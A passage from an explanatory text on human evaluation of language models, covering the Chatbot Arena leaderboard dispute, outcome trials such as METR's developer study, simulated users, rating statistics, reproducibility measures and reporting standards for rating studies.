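New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of a model that is better at pleasing Arena's voters. If one of 27 versions writes in a style that voters love, it will keep its lead after release. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best models, while Singh and colleagues see it as fitting models to the test. Which view is right depends on whether Arena's voters want what other users need, and the weak link between preference and accuracy is a reason to doubt that they do.

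Llama 4 is an example of the problem. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta had entered a version customised for human preference and should have made this clearer. Arena then arranged to test the version Meta had released to the public.

Singh and colleagues also objected that some developers get much more data from Arena than others. Developers can collect the requests that Arena's visitors send to their models and use them for training. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard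 is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a language model, so the result is not direct evidence about votes. This objection is fair, although scores on ArenaHard and Arena have been closely correlated.

Part of the disagreement about data comes from how open models are counted. Arena accused the researchers of putting open models' share at 8.8% when it was 40.9%. In the paper, 8.9% is the share for fully open-source models alone. Adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

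Both sides have a stake in this. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and had complained that those models got too little exposure. Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and in June *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

Arena has adopted some of the five changes Singh and colleagues asked for. The right-hand column below comes from Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

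| Change requested | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Developers can't stop the test of a released model. They get the results for unreleased models privately and can withdraw those models |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers can test several versions, as far as the site has room |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena can remove a model for several reasons, such as a newer version or cheaper and better rivals, with no equal shares |
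| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Released models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience |
| List every removed model | Arena keeps a public list |

Developers can therefore still choose privately among versions of a model. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This rule covers more models than Arena's original plan, which applied only to developers that had tested more than ten versions at once. However, it does not specify how many new votes are enough, whereas the original plan required 2,000. The rules also do not specify whether Arena then discards the earlier votes. If it keeps them, the new votes will reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

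*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from the dispute that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models do in long tasks with real consequences. Singh and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish this, because it mostly concerns which models get tested and how often. Trials that record outcomes are a better way to find out what preferences miss.

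### Two trials that measured outcomes

Bean and colleagues' trial at Oxford, in which people did far worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone, used ten medical scenarios. The researchers wrote them with a group of doctors, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, again no better than people without a chatbot.

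To find out why, the researchers read the conversations in 30 cases. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and that the chatbot sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that other participants got good advice but misunderstood or ignored it. A rater reading only the chatbot's final reply could easily have missed the participants' mistakes.

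The trial was in some ways closer to real use than a rating session is, because participants had to put the question in their own words, continue the conversation and make a decision. But the illness was imaginary, so they had nothing at stake. Someone reading about a severe headache can forget to mention that it began suddenly, while someone with the headache probably wouldn't. Real patients might give the chatbot better information, or they might be too frightened to think clearly, so people could do better or worse in ordinary life than they did in the trial.

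METR's trial came closer to real use because its participants did their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI for each task, which allowed a fair comparison while keeping the work realistic.

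Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the saving had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, so a survey asking the developers whether the tools saved time would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

The 19% figure is out of date. It came from only 16 developers, who mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and knew their projects unusually well. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

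METR considered even these results unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers wouldn't join a study in which they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The remaining tasks were therefore probably ones where AI mattered less. Any realistic trial of a popular tool faces this problem, because the people who benefit most may refuse to be in the comparison group.

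The finding about opinions has held up better than the one about speed. Newer tools may well save developers a lot of time, but nothing in the later results suggests that people have become good at estimating how much, so recording the time is still safer than asking them.

### Evaluation on paid work

Evaluators can also give a model the whole job instead of watching people work with it. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, does this with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the work that a paid professional delivered. The professionals took 29 hours per project on average.

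An AI agent, a model that can use software to carry out a task by itself, gets the same brief and files. For each project, three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The best agent in October 2025 had a rate of 2.5%, or one project in 40. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a best result of 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

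The format suits this sort of work. Evaluators have the brief and an acceptable example, so they don't have to imagine what the client wanted. The question also has a practical meaning, since a nearly correct drawing may be worthless to a client. But the evaluators are still standing in for the client. They don't pay for the work or find out six months later that the design leaks, and the agent can't ask what the client meant by "modern".

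OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, also compares models with professionals. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and others in the same occupation compare the results without knowing which came from a model.

In GDPval's first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. In the Remote Labor Index's first results a month later, the best agent did so in only 2.5%. GDPval's tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, and many required a document, a spreadsheet or slides. Many Remote Labor Index projects took far longer and required video, 3D models or several kinds of file that had to fit together.

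Both figures were correct, but neither measured how much of the economy's work AI could do. Even when a test uses real tasks, real professionals and careful graders, its result depends mostly on which tasks its designers included. A company deciding whether to use an agent would learn more from testing it on fifty of the company's own past projects than from either average.

### Simulated users

Because real participants are slow and expensive, many researchers simulate them. They give a language model a goal, some background facts and perhaps a personality, and have it talk to the model they are testing. The simulated participant could play someone who has missed a tablet thousands of times overnight.

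Simulated users tend to be easier to help than real ones. A model playing the patient will probably name the medicine, the dose and the time in one clear message, while a real person may type "forgot my pill what now". When Bean and colleagues had models play the participants in the Oxford trial, the models did better than the real people. Nature Asia reports that the researchers concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations had predicted the difficulties people would have.

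Two other studies from 2026 used τ-bench, a test in which a chatbot handles customers' requests, such as exchanging an order. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers. They found that when a language model played the customer instead, the choice of model could shift the same chatbot's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Compared with real people, simulated customers made the chatbot look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. They were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

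*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote too similarly to one another and rarely became frustrated, which raised the chatbot's success rate. They also gave more favourable feedback than people did. Both studies found that simulated users behave differently from real ones, but their results differ on whether this raises or lowers scores. Researchers therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount from every score.

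Simulated users are still useful for finding faults. If a chatbot tells one to take a double dose, the advice is dangerous even though no real person asked for it. Simulated users are much less useful for estimating how often real users would get that advice, or what they would do with it. A researcher who wants such estimates could first run a small trial with people and check whether the simulated users ask similar questions, leave out similar facts and give up at similar points.

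Since July 2026, Arena has also used simulated votes to give new models a provisional score until enough people have voted. The simulated votes come from a reward model trained on millions of past votes. When Arena tested this method on models released after the training data ended, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation above 0.98. When two models were more than ten points apart, the simulated votes picked the better one over 90% of the time.

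This departs less from real use than simulating a whole conversation does, because the requests still come from real users and real votes soon replace the simulated ones. The results are impressive, but they show only that the reward model predicts Arena's votes, including any mistakes that voters share.

### Privacy and consent

Real conversations would avoid many of these problems, since the questions, follow-ups and stakes are all genuine. But people who ask a chatbot about their medicines may not have agreed to let researchers read the conversation. Reiter lists informed consent, voluntary participation, avoidance of harm and protection of personal data as the usual conditions for research with people. He cites Facebook as a company that failed to tell people they were in an experiment. Many universities require an ethics board to approve a study, which can take weeks even in simple cases,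 but the rules for companies are weaker.

Arena asks for permission through its terms and tells visitors that it may share their conversations with researchers and developers. It uses software to remove personal details before sharing them, and recommends that visitors leave out sensitive information. This advice is sensible, but it makes the conversations less realistic, because someone who follows it may omit a diagnosis or debt that made the question difficult, or ask the question elsewhere.

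Removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a message. A message that mentions a rare illness, a small town and a custody dispute could identify its writer to anyone who knows them. It may also describe a former partner who never agreed to its use.

Researchers can ask people to look through their conversations and donate them, but people will probably hold back the embarrassing ones, which may be where a chatbot did the most harm. Researchers can also have a language model read the conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did in their study of disempowerment. People then need to read only a few, to check the model's ratings.

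Trials in ordinary life face a stricter limit. Reiter notes that researchers who put a system into real use must show that it won't harm people, or that its benefits outweigh the risks, and that approval on the second ground takes a long time. Nobody could justify giving answer B to real patients to see how many take two tablets, so researchers will have to keep using hypothetical cases to study mistakes like that.

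## Calculating results and checking that they repeat

Votes on pairs of answers don't form a ranking by themselves. Suppose raters compare three models, X, Y and Z, 100 times per pair. X beats Y 64 times, Y beats Z 64 times, and X beats Z only 60 times. X clearly comes first, but the size of its lead is less clear. If X is well ahead of Y, and Y is well ahead of Z, X should have beaten Z more often than it did.

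### From votes to ratings

Researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model to reconcile such results. It gives each model a single rating, *R*. On the 400-point scale that Arena uses, the formula is:

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_X − R_Y)/400))

For a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, X's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

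A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With this formula, those ratings predict the same total number of wins for each model as it actually got. X won 124 of its 200 comparisons. If X is 57 points above Y, and Y is 57 points above Z, the formula predicts 58 wins for X over Y and 66 over Z, which add up to 124. X actually beat Y 64 times and Z 60 times. The predictions differ from these counts because no set of ratings matches every pair's result exactly.

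Only the differences between models' ratings matter, so evaluators have to fix one rating as a reference for the others. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena fixed an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and set the other ratings relative to it.

### Ties

The basic formula has no place for a tie. Davidson's version adds one. If *d* is the gap between X and Y in natural-log units (100 points is about 0.58), the three outcomes have these probabilities:

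- X wins: e^(d/2) / S
- tie: ν / S
- Y wins: e^(−d/2) / S

*S* is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number ν describes how readily raters declare a tie, and the computer estimates both ν and the ratings from the votes. When two models have equal ratings, the chance of a tie is ν/(2 + ν). This chance falls as the gap between their ratings grows. Petrova and colleagues used this version for HUMAINE, with a separate ν for each of their five dimensions.

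Suppose X leads Y by 100 points. If equally rated models would tie 10% of the time, X wins about 58% of comparisons and loses 33%. If equally rated models would tie 65% of the time, X wins only 23% and loses 13%. In both cases X wins 64% of the comparisons that have a winner.

Researchers can handle ties more simply by discarding them or by counting each one as half a win and half a loss, as Chatbot Arena did. Discarding ties leaves X's lead at 100 points but hides how often raters saw no difference. Counting them as halves would shrink the lead to about 90 points in the first case and 35 in the second. A small gap therefore means something different on a criterion with many ties than on one with few.

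### Combining groups that disagree

A panel of raters rarely matches the make-up of the population a study is about. Suppose half the panel is under 35, but only 30% of the population is. X wins 60% of the votes from the under-35s and 45% from everyone else. The plain average is 52.5%, so X seems to be ahead. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45%, or 49.5%, which puts X slightly behind.

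Weighting makes the result less precise because it magnifies the random errors in the votes that count for more. In this example, 1,000 weighted raters would give about as precise a result as 860 raters from a panel that already matched the population. Weighting also corrects only for characteristics that the researchers recorded. If they recorded age but not interest in AI, for example, weighting could correct the mix of ages but leave AI enthusiasts overrepresented. HUMAINE's statistical model adds together separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't represent a preference specific to one combination, such as young conservatives. The safety ratings in DICES suggest that combinations can matter.

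Win rates for small groups are also unreliable. Suppose X wins 52% of all votes but 9 out of 12 in one group. Twelve votes are too few to justify reporting 75% for that group, but reporting 52% would ignore its votes. Partial pooling gives an estimate in between, which is closer to the overall result when the group has few votes. If the overall result counts as 50 extra votes, 26 of them for X, the estimate for the group is (9 + 26)/(12 + 50), or 56%. With 900 wins out of 1,200, it would be 74%. In practice, software uses the data to set the weight of the overall result, and gives it less weight when groups differ widely.

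HUMAINE needed a method like partial pooling because it had little data on each pair of models. Each demographic group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, but 28 models form 378 pairs, so each group made only about five to seven comparisons per pair. But partial pooling will make a small group with very unusual tastes look more ordinary than it is.

An overall score can hide differences between groups of raters and between criteria, however carefully researchers calculate it. If X wins 70% of the votes in one half of the population and 30% in the other, it wins 50% overall, just as it would if nobody could tell the models apart. A company should probably offer its users both models in the first case and pick the cheaper one in the second. HUMAINE's overall ranking didn't show the differences between age groups, or that Grok-3 came second for task performance but eighth for communication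 style.

Sometimes voters' combined preferences don't produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three models in the orders X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y. Two-thirds of voters then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. The Bradley–Terry ratings are equal and predict an even split for every pair, although the actual split is two to one. Readers could easily see this in the results for each pair, but a leaderboard usually shows only the ratings.

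### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues investigated how few votes they could delete to change which model ranked first. They couldn't test every possible set of votes, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and recalculated the ratings. In a set of 57,477 older votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two changed which model ranked first.

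In both votes, the second-place model, a version of GPT-4, lost to a much lower-ranked model, one in 43rd place and the other in 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote moves a rating in proportion to how far the result differs from the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its rating 19 times as much as a win raises it.

The researchers searched for the most damaging votes to delete, and deleting two at random would almost never change the leader. They also swapped the top two basketball teams in a record of 109,892 NBA games by deleting 17 games. Still, the result shows that the top two models were practically tied, so rank was not a good reason to choose one over the other.

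The ranking from MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much more robust. The researchers had to delete 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader. They suggest that the ranking was more robust because of the experts and the questions. That is plausible, but MT-bench compared only six models, and a wide gap between first and second place would have had the same effect. Rankings based on automated judges' votes were not consistently more or less robust than those based on human votes.

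Margins of error only partly solve the problem. Even when one model ranked alone at the top after allowing for uncertainty, the researchers sometimes found a small set of votes whose removal ended its sole lead. Careless voting may be a more realistic worry than missing votes. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

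### How many comparisons a study needs

Researchers can work out how many votes they need before collecting any. They first choose the smallest difference they want to be able to detect. They also choose a significance level, usually 5%, which means that a study of two equally good models will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. Finally they choose the power, usually 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell a true win rate *p* from an even 50%, the number of comparisons is about:

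*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a win rate of 55%, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.42)², or about 1.95, and the denominator is 0.0025, so the study needs about 780 comparisons.

| True win rate | Lead on the 400-point scale | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 points | 19,600 |
| 52% | 14 points | 4,900 |
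| 55% | 35 points | 780 |
| 60% | 70 points | 190 |
| 70% | 147 points | 47 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, which is why small improvements between versions of a model are so expensive to confirm.

A study with 170 comparisons has 80% power only if the true win rate is about 61% or higher. If the true rate is 55%, the study has about a one in four chance of detecting a difference between the models. A result is significant only if one model wins at least 98 of the 170 comparisons, or 57.6%, so small studies that detect a difference of this size exaggerate it. The rest report "no significant difference", which readers can easily mistake for evidence that the models are equally good.

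Ties further raise the number of comparisons needed because they don't favour either model. If raters declare a tie in 20% of comparisons, the study needs about 975 to get 780 with a winner. At the 65% tie rate for trust in HUMAINE, it would need about 2,200.

### Ratings that aren't independent

These calculations assume that the comparisons are independent, but repeated votes by one person aren't. Someone who likes short answers will keep choosing the terser model, so their twentieth vote adds much less information than a new rater's first.

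If each person gives *m* ratings, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then *n* ratings are worth about:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose 39 people make 20 comparisons each, for a total of 780, and ρ is 0.1. Dividing 780 by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, shows that these comparisons are equivalent to about 270 independent ones. The study can reliably detect a win rate of about 58.5%, but not 55%. More ratings from the same 39 people would help little, because the total could never be equivalent to more than 390 independent comparisons. To detect 55%, the researchers would need about 113 people making 20 comparisons each, or 780 people making one.

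Repeated ratings of one prompt cause the same problem. If 780 people compare two models' answers about the missed tablet, the study will show which answer people prefer but very little about how the models handle other questions. Ten prompts with 78 raters each are only a little better. If ρ between ratings of the same prompt is again 0.1, the 780 comparisons give about as much information as 90 independent ones.

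Researchers can allow for both kinds of repetition with a statistical model that has separate terms for people and prompts. They can also estimate the margin of error by resampling people and prompts, each with all their votes, instead of single votes. A simpler precaution is to spread the same number of ratings over more people and prompts when designing the study.

Published studies don't always take this into account. Yao and colleagues tested a program that writes reading questions and answers for children's stories. Five people rated the readability of output from this program, an older program and a human writer on a scale from 1 to 5. The significance tests treated the ratings, about 240 for each source, as independent. *ReproHum #0031-01* (Braun, 2025) repeated the study with five new raters and the same tests. The *p*-values in both studies are therefore probably too small. A generally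 harsh rater has little effect on the comparison, because that person marks down all three sources. But each person rated about 48 items from each source, so one rater's dislike of a particular program's style could count 48 times.

### Measuring whether a result repeats

Reproducibility is the degree to which repeating a whole study gives the same result. The direct test is to run the study again and compare the results. A small *p*-value can't establish reproducibility, and a high kappa can't either, because five raters can agree with one another and still differ from the next five.

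Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, quantified the comparison with a measure from metrology, the science of measurement. One of her examples is an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, which was weighed seven times over 30 years, with results between 87.2 and 92 grams. Museum records show that most of the change came from a 1991 treatment that removed dirt and corrosion. Without those records, nobody could have told whether the scales or the ring had changed.

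The measure, CV*, is the spread of the results as a percentage of their mean, with two corrections for small samples. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, gives the formula, which, expressed as a percentage, is:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s*\* / *m*

Here *n* is the number of results, *m* is their mean, and *s*\* is their standard deviation, corrected because small samples tend to understate it. A lower CV\* means better reproducibility.

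In Yao and colleagues' study, the new program got an average readability score of 4.71. In Braun's repeat it got 3.85. The calculation goes like this:

1. Subtract 1 from each score so that the scale starts at zero, which gives 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Their mean is 3.28.
3. Their standard deviation is 0.608. With two results, the correction divides this by 0.798, which gives 0.762.
4. Dividing 0.762 by 3.28 gives 0.232.
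5. Multiplying by 1 + 1/8 gives 0.261, so CV* is about 26.

With only two results, there is a shortcut. CV* is then almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their mean (0.86/3.28).

The first step, shifting the scale to start at zero, can change CV* substantially. Scales of 1 to 5 and 0 to 4 carry the same information, but the higher numbers on the first raise the mean and make the gap look smaller. Without the shift, CV* would have been 20. In another repeat, *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) had three PhD students rank explanations of fact-checks from first to third. They left the average ranks on a scale starting at 1 and reported CV* values between 6.5 and 8.5. When the ranks are shifted to start at zero, almost the same comparison gives about 18.

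That change would move the study into a different band. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They set these bands after collecting many repeats, so "good" means good by the standards of the field. Scores from a study rated good may still be too imprecise for a particular decision.

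By these bands, the readability study had medium reproducibility on average. Yet all three sources stayed in the same order:

| Source of the questions | Original score | Repeat score | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.5 |
| New program | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.1 |
| Older program | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.9 |

Three sources would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, so the matching order is only modest evidence by itself. But an earlier repeat with undergraduate raters produced the same order too. The conclusion that the new program writes more readable questions than the older one therefore looks sound, despite the faulty significance tests.

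The new program's score fell by 0.86 between the two studies, more than its original lead of 0.63 over the older program. Anyone who compared its score in the repeat (3.85) with the older program's score in the original (4.08) would have concluded that the older program was better. Comparing scores across studies is therefore risky even when the scale, the criterion and the texts are the same.

Braun suggests several reasons for the fall. The definition of readability was vague, all five new raters worked on language technology whereas two of the original five were education experts, and people may have come to expect more of computer-written text since ChatGPT. The last explanation isn't very convincing, because the undergraduates' repeat also appeared well after ChatGPT, in 2024, and its scores were all within 0.25 of the originals. On the shifted scale, its CV* values were between about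 3 and 6. The original study's reproducibility therefore looks either good or medium, depending on which repeat one reads. This is a reason to collect at least three results, as Belz recommends, before judging a study's reproducibility.

The same gap between scores also gives a higher CV* when the scores are low. A gap of half a point gives a CV* of about 14 if the mean is 3.5, and about 100 if the mean is 0.5. Researchers therefore usually also report other measures, such as the correlation between the two sets of scores and the share of system pairs that stay in the same order.

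### What the repeat studies found

*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) estimated that outsiders could repeat only about 5% of human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with the original researchers' help. Among the early repeats it reviewed, the best result was a CV* of 6.11, for a simple task in which raters said which of two positions a text supported. Most of the others were much worse, and none of the repeats that compared systems ranked all the systems in the same order as the original study on every criterion.

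ReproHum, a project involving laboratories around the world, aimed to collect better evidence. Its organisers got missing details from the original researchers, and partner laboratories then repeated selected experiments, each covering one criterion on one dataset. The laboratories reported their results through ReproNLP, a yearly event. At first they tried to copy every detail of the originals. They later decided that this was impossible, and that a good evaluation should give similar results despite minor differences anyway.

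The 2025 overview lists 26 experiments from three years of repeats. Eight had a CV* below 10, 13 were between 10 and 30, and five were above 30. These are some of the best and worst:

| What raters judged | How they judged it | Raters in the original and each repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | Picked the best and worst of four | 7, 7 | 1.08 |
| Clarity | Scored from 1 to 7 | 60, 60 | 3.44 |
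| Whether a rewording kept the meaning | Picked the better of two | Unknown, 120, 120 | 4.11 |
| Readability of questions for children | Scored from 1 to 5 | 5, 5 | 25.85 |
| Whether a rewording kept the meaning | Set a slider from 0 to 100 | 6, 6 | 29.86 |
| Factual truth of definitions | Answered yes or no | 2, 2 | 58.71 |
| Facts contradicted by the data | Counted them | 131, 167, 144 | 84.78 |
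| Redundancies | Counted them | 2, 2 | 149.72 |

The scores for the summaries, which raters judged by best-worst scaling, matched most closely. The four sources originally scored 0.26, 0.06, −0.13 and −0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, and scored 0.25, 0.08, −0.13 and −0.19 with seven new raters.

The factual truth experiment reproduced worst in the 2025 round. Two raters, who could look things up online, judged whether computer-written definitions of scientific terms contained errors. In the original study, both raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three programs. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between the programs disappeared.

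Belz and colleagues then gave the same task to language models, which ranked the programs in the same order as the original study. They think this makes the original result more likely to be right, but point out that the new raters may have been careful but unusual. Using language models to decide between two human studies is also partly circular, because researchers rely on human ratings to find out whether automated judges can be trusted.

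Belz and colleagues see several patterns in the 26 experiments. Those with more raters tended to repeat better. Of the 14 in which the original study or a repeat clearly had at least seven raters throughout, 13 had a CV* below 23. Offering fewer options also seemed to help, since seven of the experiments with a CV* below 11 gave raters no more than three. Simpler judgements repeated better than demanding ones, such as checking facts. The average CV* was 16.35 for comparisons and 23.06 for direct ratings.

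The last pattern is weaker than the averages suggest. The averages cover only 11 comparison experiments and 10 direct-rating experiments, some of which come from the same studies. Without two very poor direct-rating results, 55.52 and 58.71, the average for direct ratings would be about 14.5, which is better than the average for comparisons. The median is also better for direct ratings, at about 18.2, than for comparisons, at about 20.5.

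Comparisons have a built-in advantage on this measure, too. Braun's raters were stricter than the original ones, so all three scores fell, and this produced much of the CV*. Raters who pick a best and a worst summary can't lower every score, because each pick in favour of one source comes with a pick against another, so their strictness doesn't affect the scores. This is useful for someone who only wants to know which model is better, but it doesn't mean that the raters' judgements of quality were more stable.

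The other patterns are hard to separate from one another. The table's two experiments on rewordings assessed much the same criterion, and the one that used comparisons gave far more consistent results across repeats. It ranked all its systems in the same order both times, while the slider experiment kept only 6 of 15 pairs of systems in the same order and moved one system from first place to last. But the comparison experiment also had 120 raters in each repeat, while the slider experiment had six, so either the rating method or the number of raters could explain the result.

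Every pattern has exceptions. The clarity experiment used direct ratings with seven options and had one of the lowest CV* values, perhaps because it had 60 raters. The factual truth experiment offered only "yes" and "no" and had one of the highest. Three experiments with just three raters each had CV* values below 10. Counts of contradicted facts repeated poorly even with well over 100 raters, though the same study's count of supported facts had a CV* of only 11.88. If there were few contradictions to count, the low mean would have inflated the CV* for contradicted facts. Nobody measured how demanding the tasks were, so it is easy to call a task demanding after seeing that its results repeated poorly.

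These are therefore associations, and they come from a few experiments. The texts in the 2025 round also came from programs published between 2019 and 2022, whose quality probably varied more than that of today's chatbots. Raters may find it harder to rank two good chatbots the same way twice.

The case for more raters is still strong because it doesn't depend on these experiments. Averaging over more people reduces random error, and a larger panel is less likely to consist mostly of unusual people. The case for comparisons and short scales needs a different kind of test. Researchers could randomly split a large pool of similar raters into groups, have each group judge the same texts in a different format, and repeat the experiment several times. ReproNLP probably won't run such a test, since its organisers expect the 2025 round to be the last.

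## Written protocols and the case for a common standard

Nobody can repeat a rating study without knowing what its raters saw and did, and published papers seldom explain this fully. Mei and colleagues measured how much of this information papers leave out. They used keywords and language models to search 9,172 papers from the main language technology conferences of 2023 to 2025, and found 1,891 that appeared to include human evaluation of longer pieces of computer-written text. They then read a sample from 2024 and 2025 by hand and kept the 284 papers that did include it.

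### What papers leave out

The researchers checked each paper for 20 pieces of information about the task, the raters and the analysis. They expected most studies to report about 15 or 16, since some items don't apply to every design. The median paper reported seven. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. The table shows 15 of the items.

| Information | Papers that give it |
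|---|---|
| Criteria | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Any description of the raters' background | 71% |
| Reasons for choosing the criteria | 52% |
| Guidelines for raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Source of the raters | 35% |
| Method of settling disagreements | 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Rating interface | 28% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
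| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

Among papers that reported these numbers, the median study had three raters and 170 texts, though the number of texts ranged from 10 to 23,040. A study of the median size can reliably detect only a large difference between two models.

Mei and colleagues scored leniently, giving credit for any mention of an item, so one vague sentence of instructions would have counted as guidelines. But some of the gaps come from how the studies were done rather than from careless reporting. A team that never did a power analysis can't report one, and a team that settles every disagreement by discussion has less need to report agreement. A score of seven out of 20 therefore doesn't mean that the authors left out 13 facts they knew.

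The coding was only moderately reliable. The researchers tested three of their five coders on five papers, comparing their answers with those agreed by the other two. On yes-or-no questions, the coders matched the agreed answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. But a sample paragraph in the paper, meant to show others how to describe a rating study, gives 73% and 0.54 for the same questions. For multiple-choice questions, the kappa is about 0.5 in the methods section and 0.25 to 0.3 in the sample paragraph. The paper therefore reports its coders' agreement but leaves readers unsure which figures are right. Coding errors hardly threaten the main finding, because an item that coders found in a tenth of papers would still be rare if they had missed a few.

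Describing human ratings well matters more as they become scarcer. Mei and colleagues found that the share of papers on longer texts that included any human evaluation fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. About half of the papers they read by hand also used automated judges. Papers that used human ratings to check a judge described those ratings no better than other papers did.

### Asking the researchers

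Details missing from a paper can still be recovered if the researchers have them. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the ReproHum project's attempt to get such details. The team found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and excluded those with studies that would be hard to repeat, for example because they needed doctors as raters or would cost more than $2,000 in payments. The team then emailed one author per paper for the remaining 116.

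Only 39% replied, even after reminders, and only 20 gave enough information to continue. The most common problem was that the person who had run the study, usually a graduate student, had moved on and nobody had kept the files. After further rounds of questions, the team had full details of experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116.

The team chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws, errors or bugs in five of them. Some were serious enough to make the original conclusions unsafe. The team found these problems only because it needed every detail to repeat the experiments, so a fuller description might have let reviewers catch them before publication.

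About half of the 116 papers didn't make the number of raters clear, compared with 23% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read. The lower figure may reflect a real improvement, but the two teams selected papers differently, and Mei's team was generous in giving papers credit for reporting the number.

### The HEDS datasheet

Researchers are less likely to lose details if they write them down at the start. The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form for this purpose. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) presents its third version, which has five sections.

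The first identifies the study and records where readers can find the paper and materials and whom they can contact. The second describes the systems that produced the texts, including their inputs, outputs, task and languages.

Section three of the form covers the texts, the raters and the conditions. Researchers state how many outputs they used from each system and whether they chose them at random or by hand. They also report the result of a power analysis, which the form says every evaluation should have. They then state whether the raters were experts, what training they had, whether the researchers already knew them and whether any of the researchers were raters themselves. Other questions cover quality checks, time limits and whether people worked in a laboratory, in a place of their choice or in a real situation.

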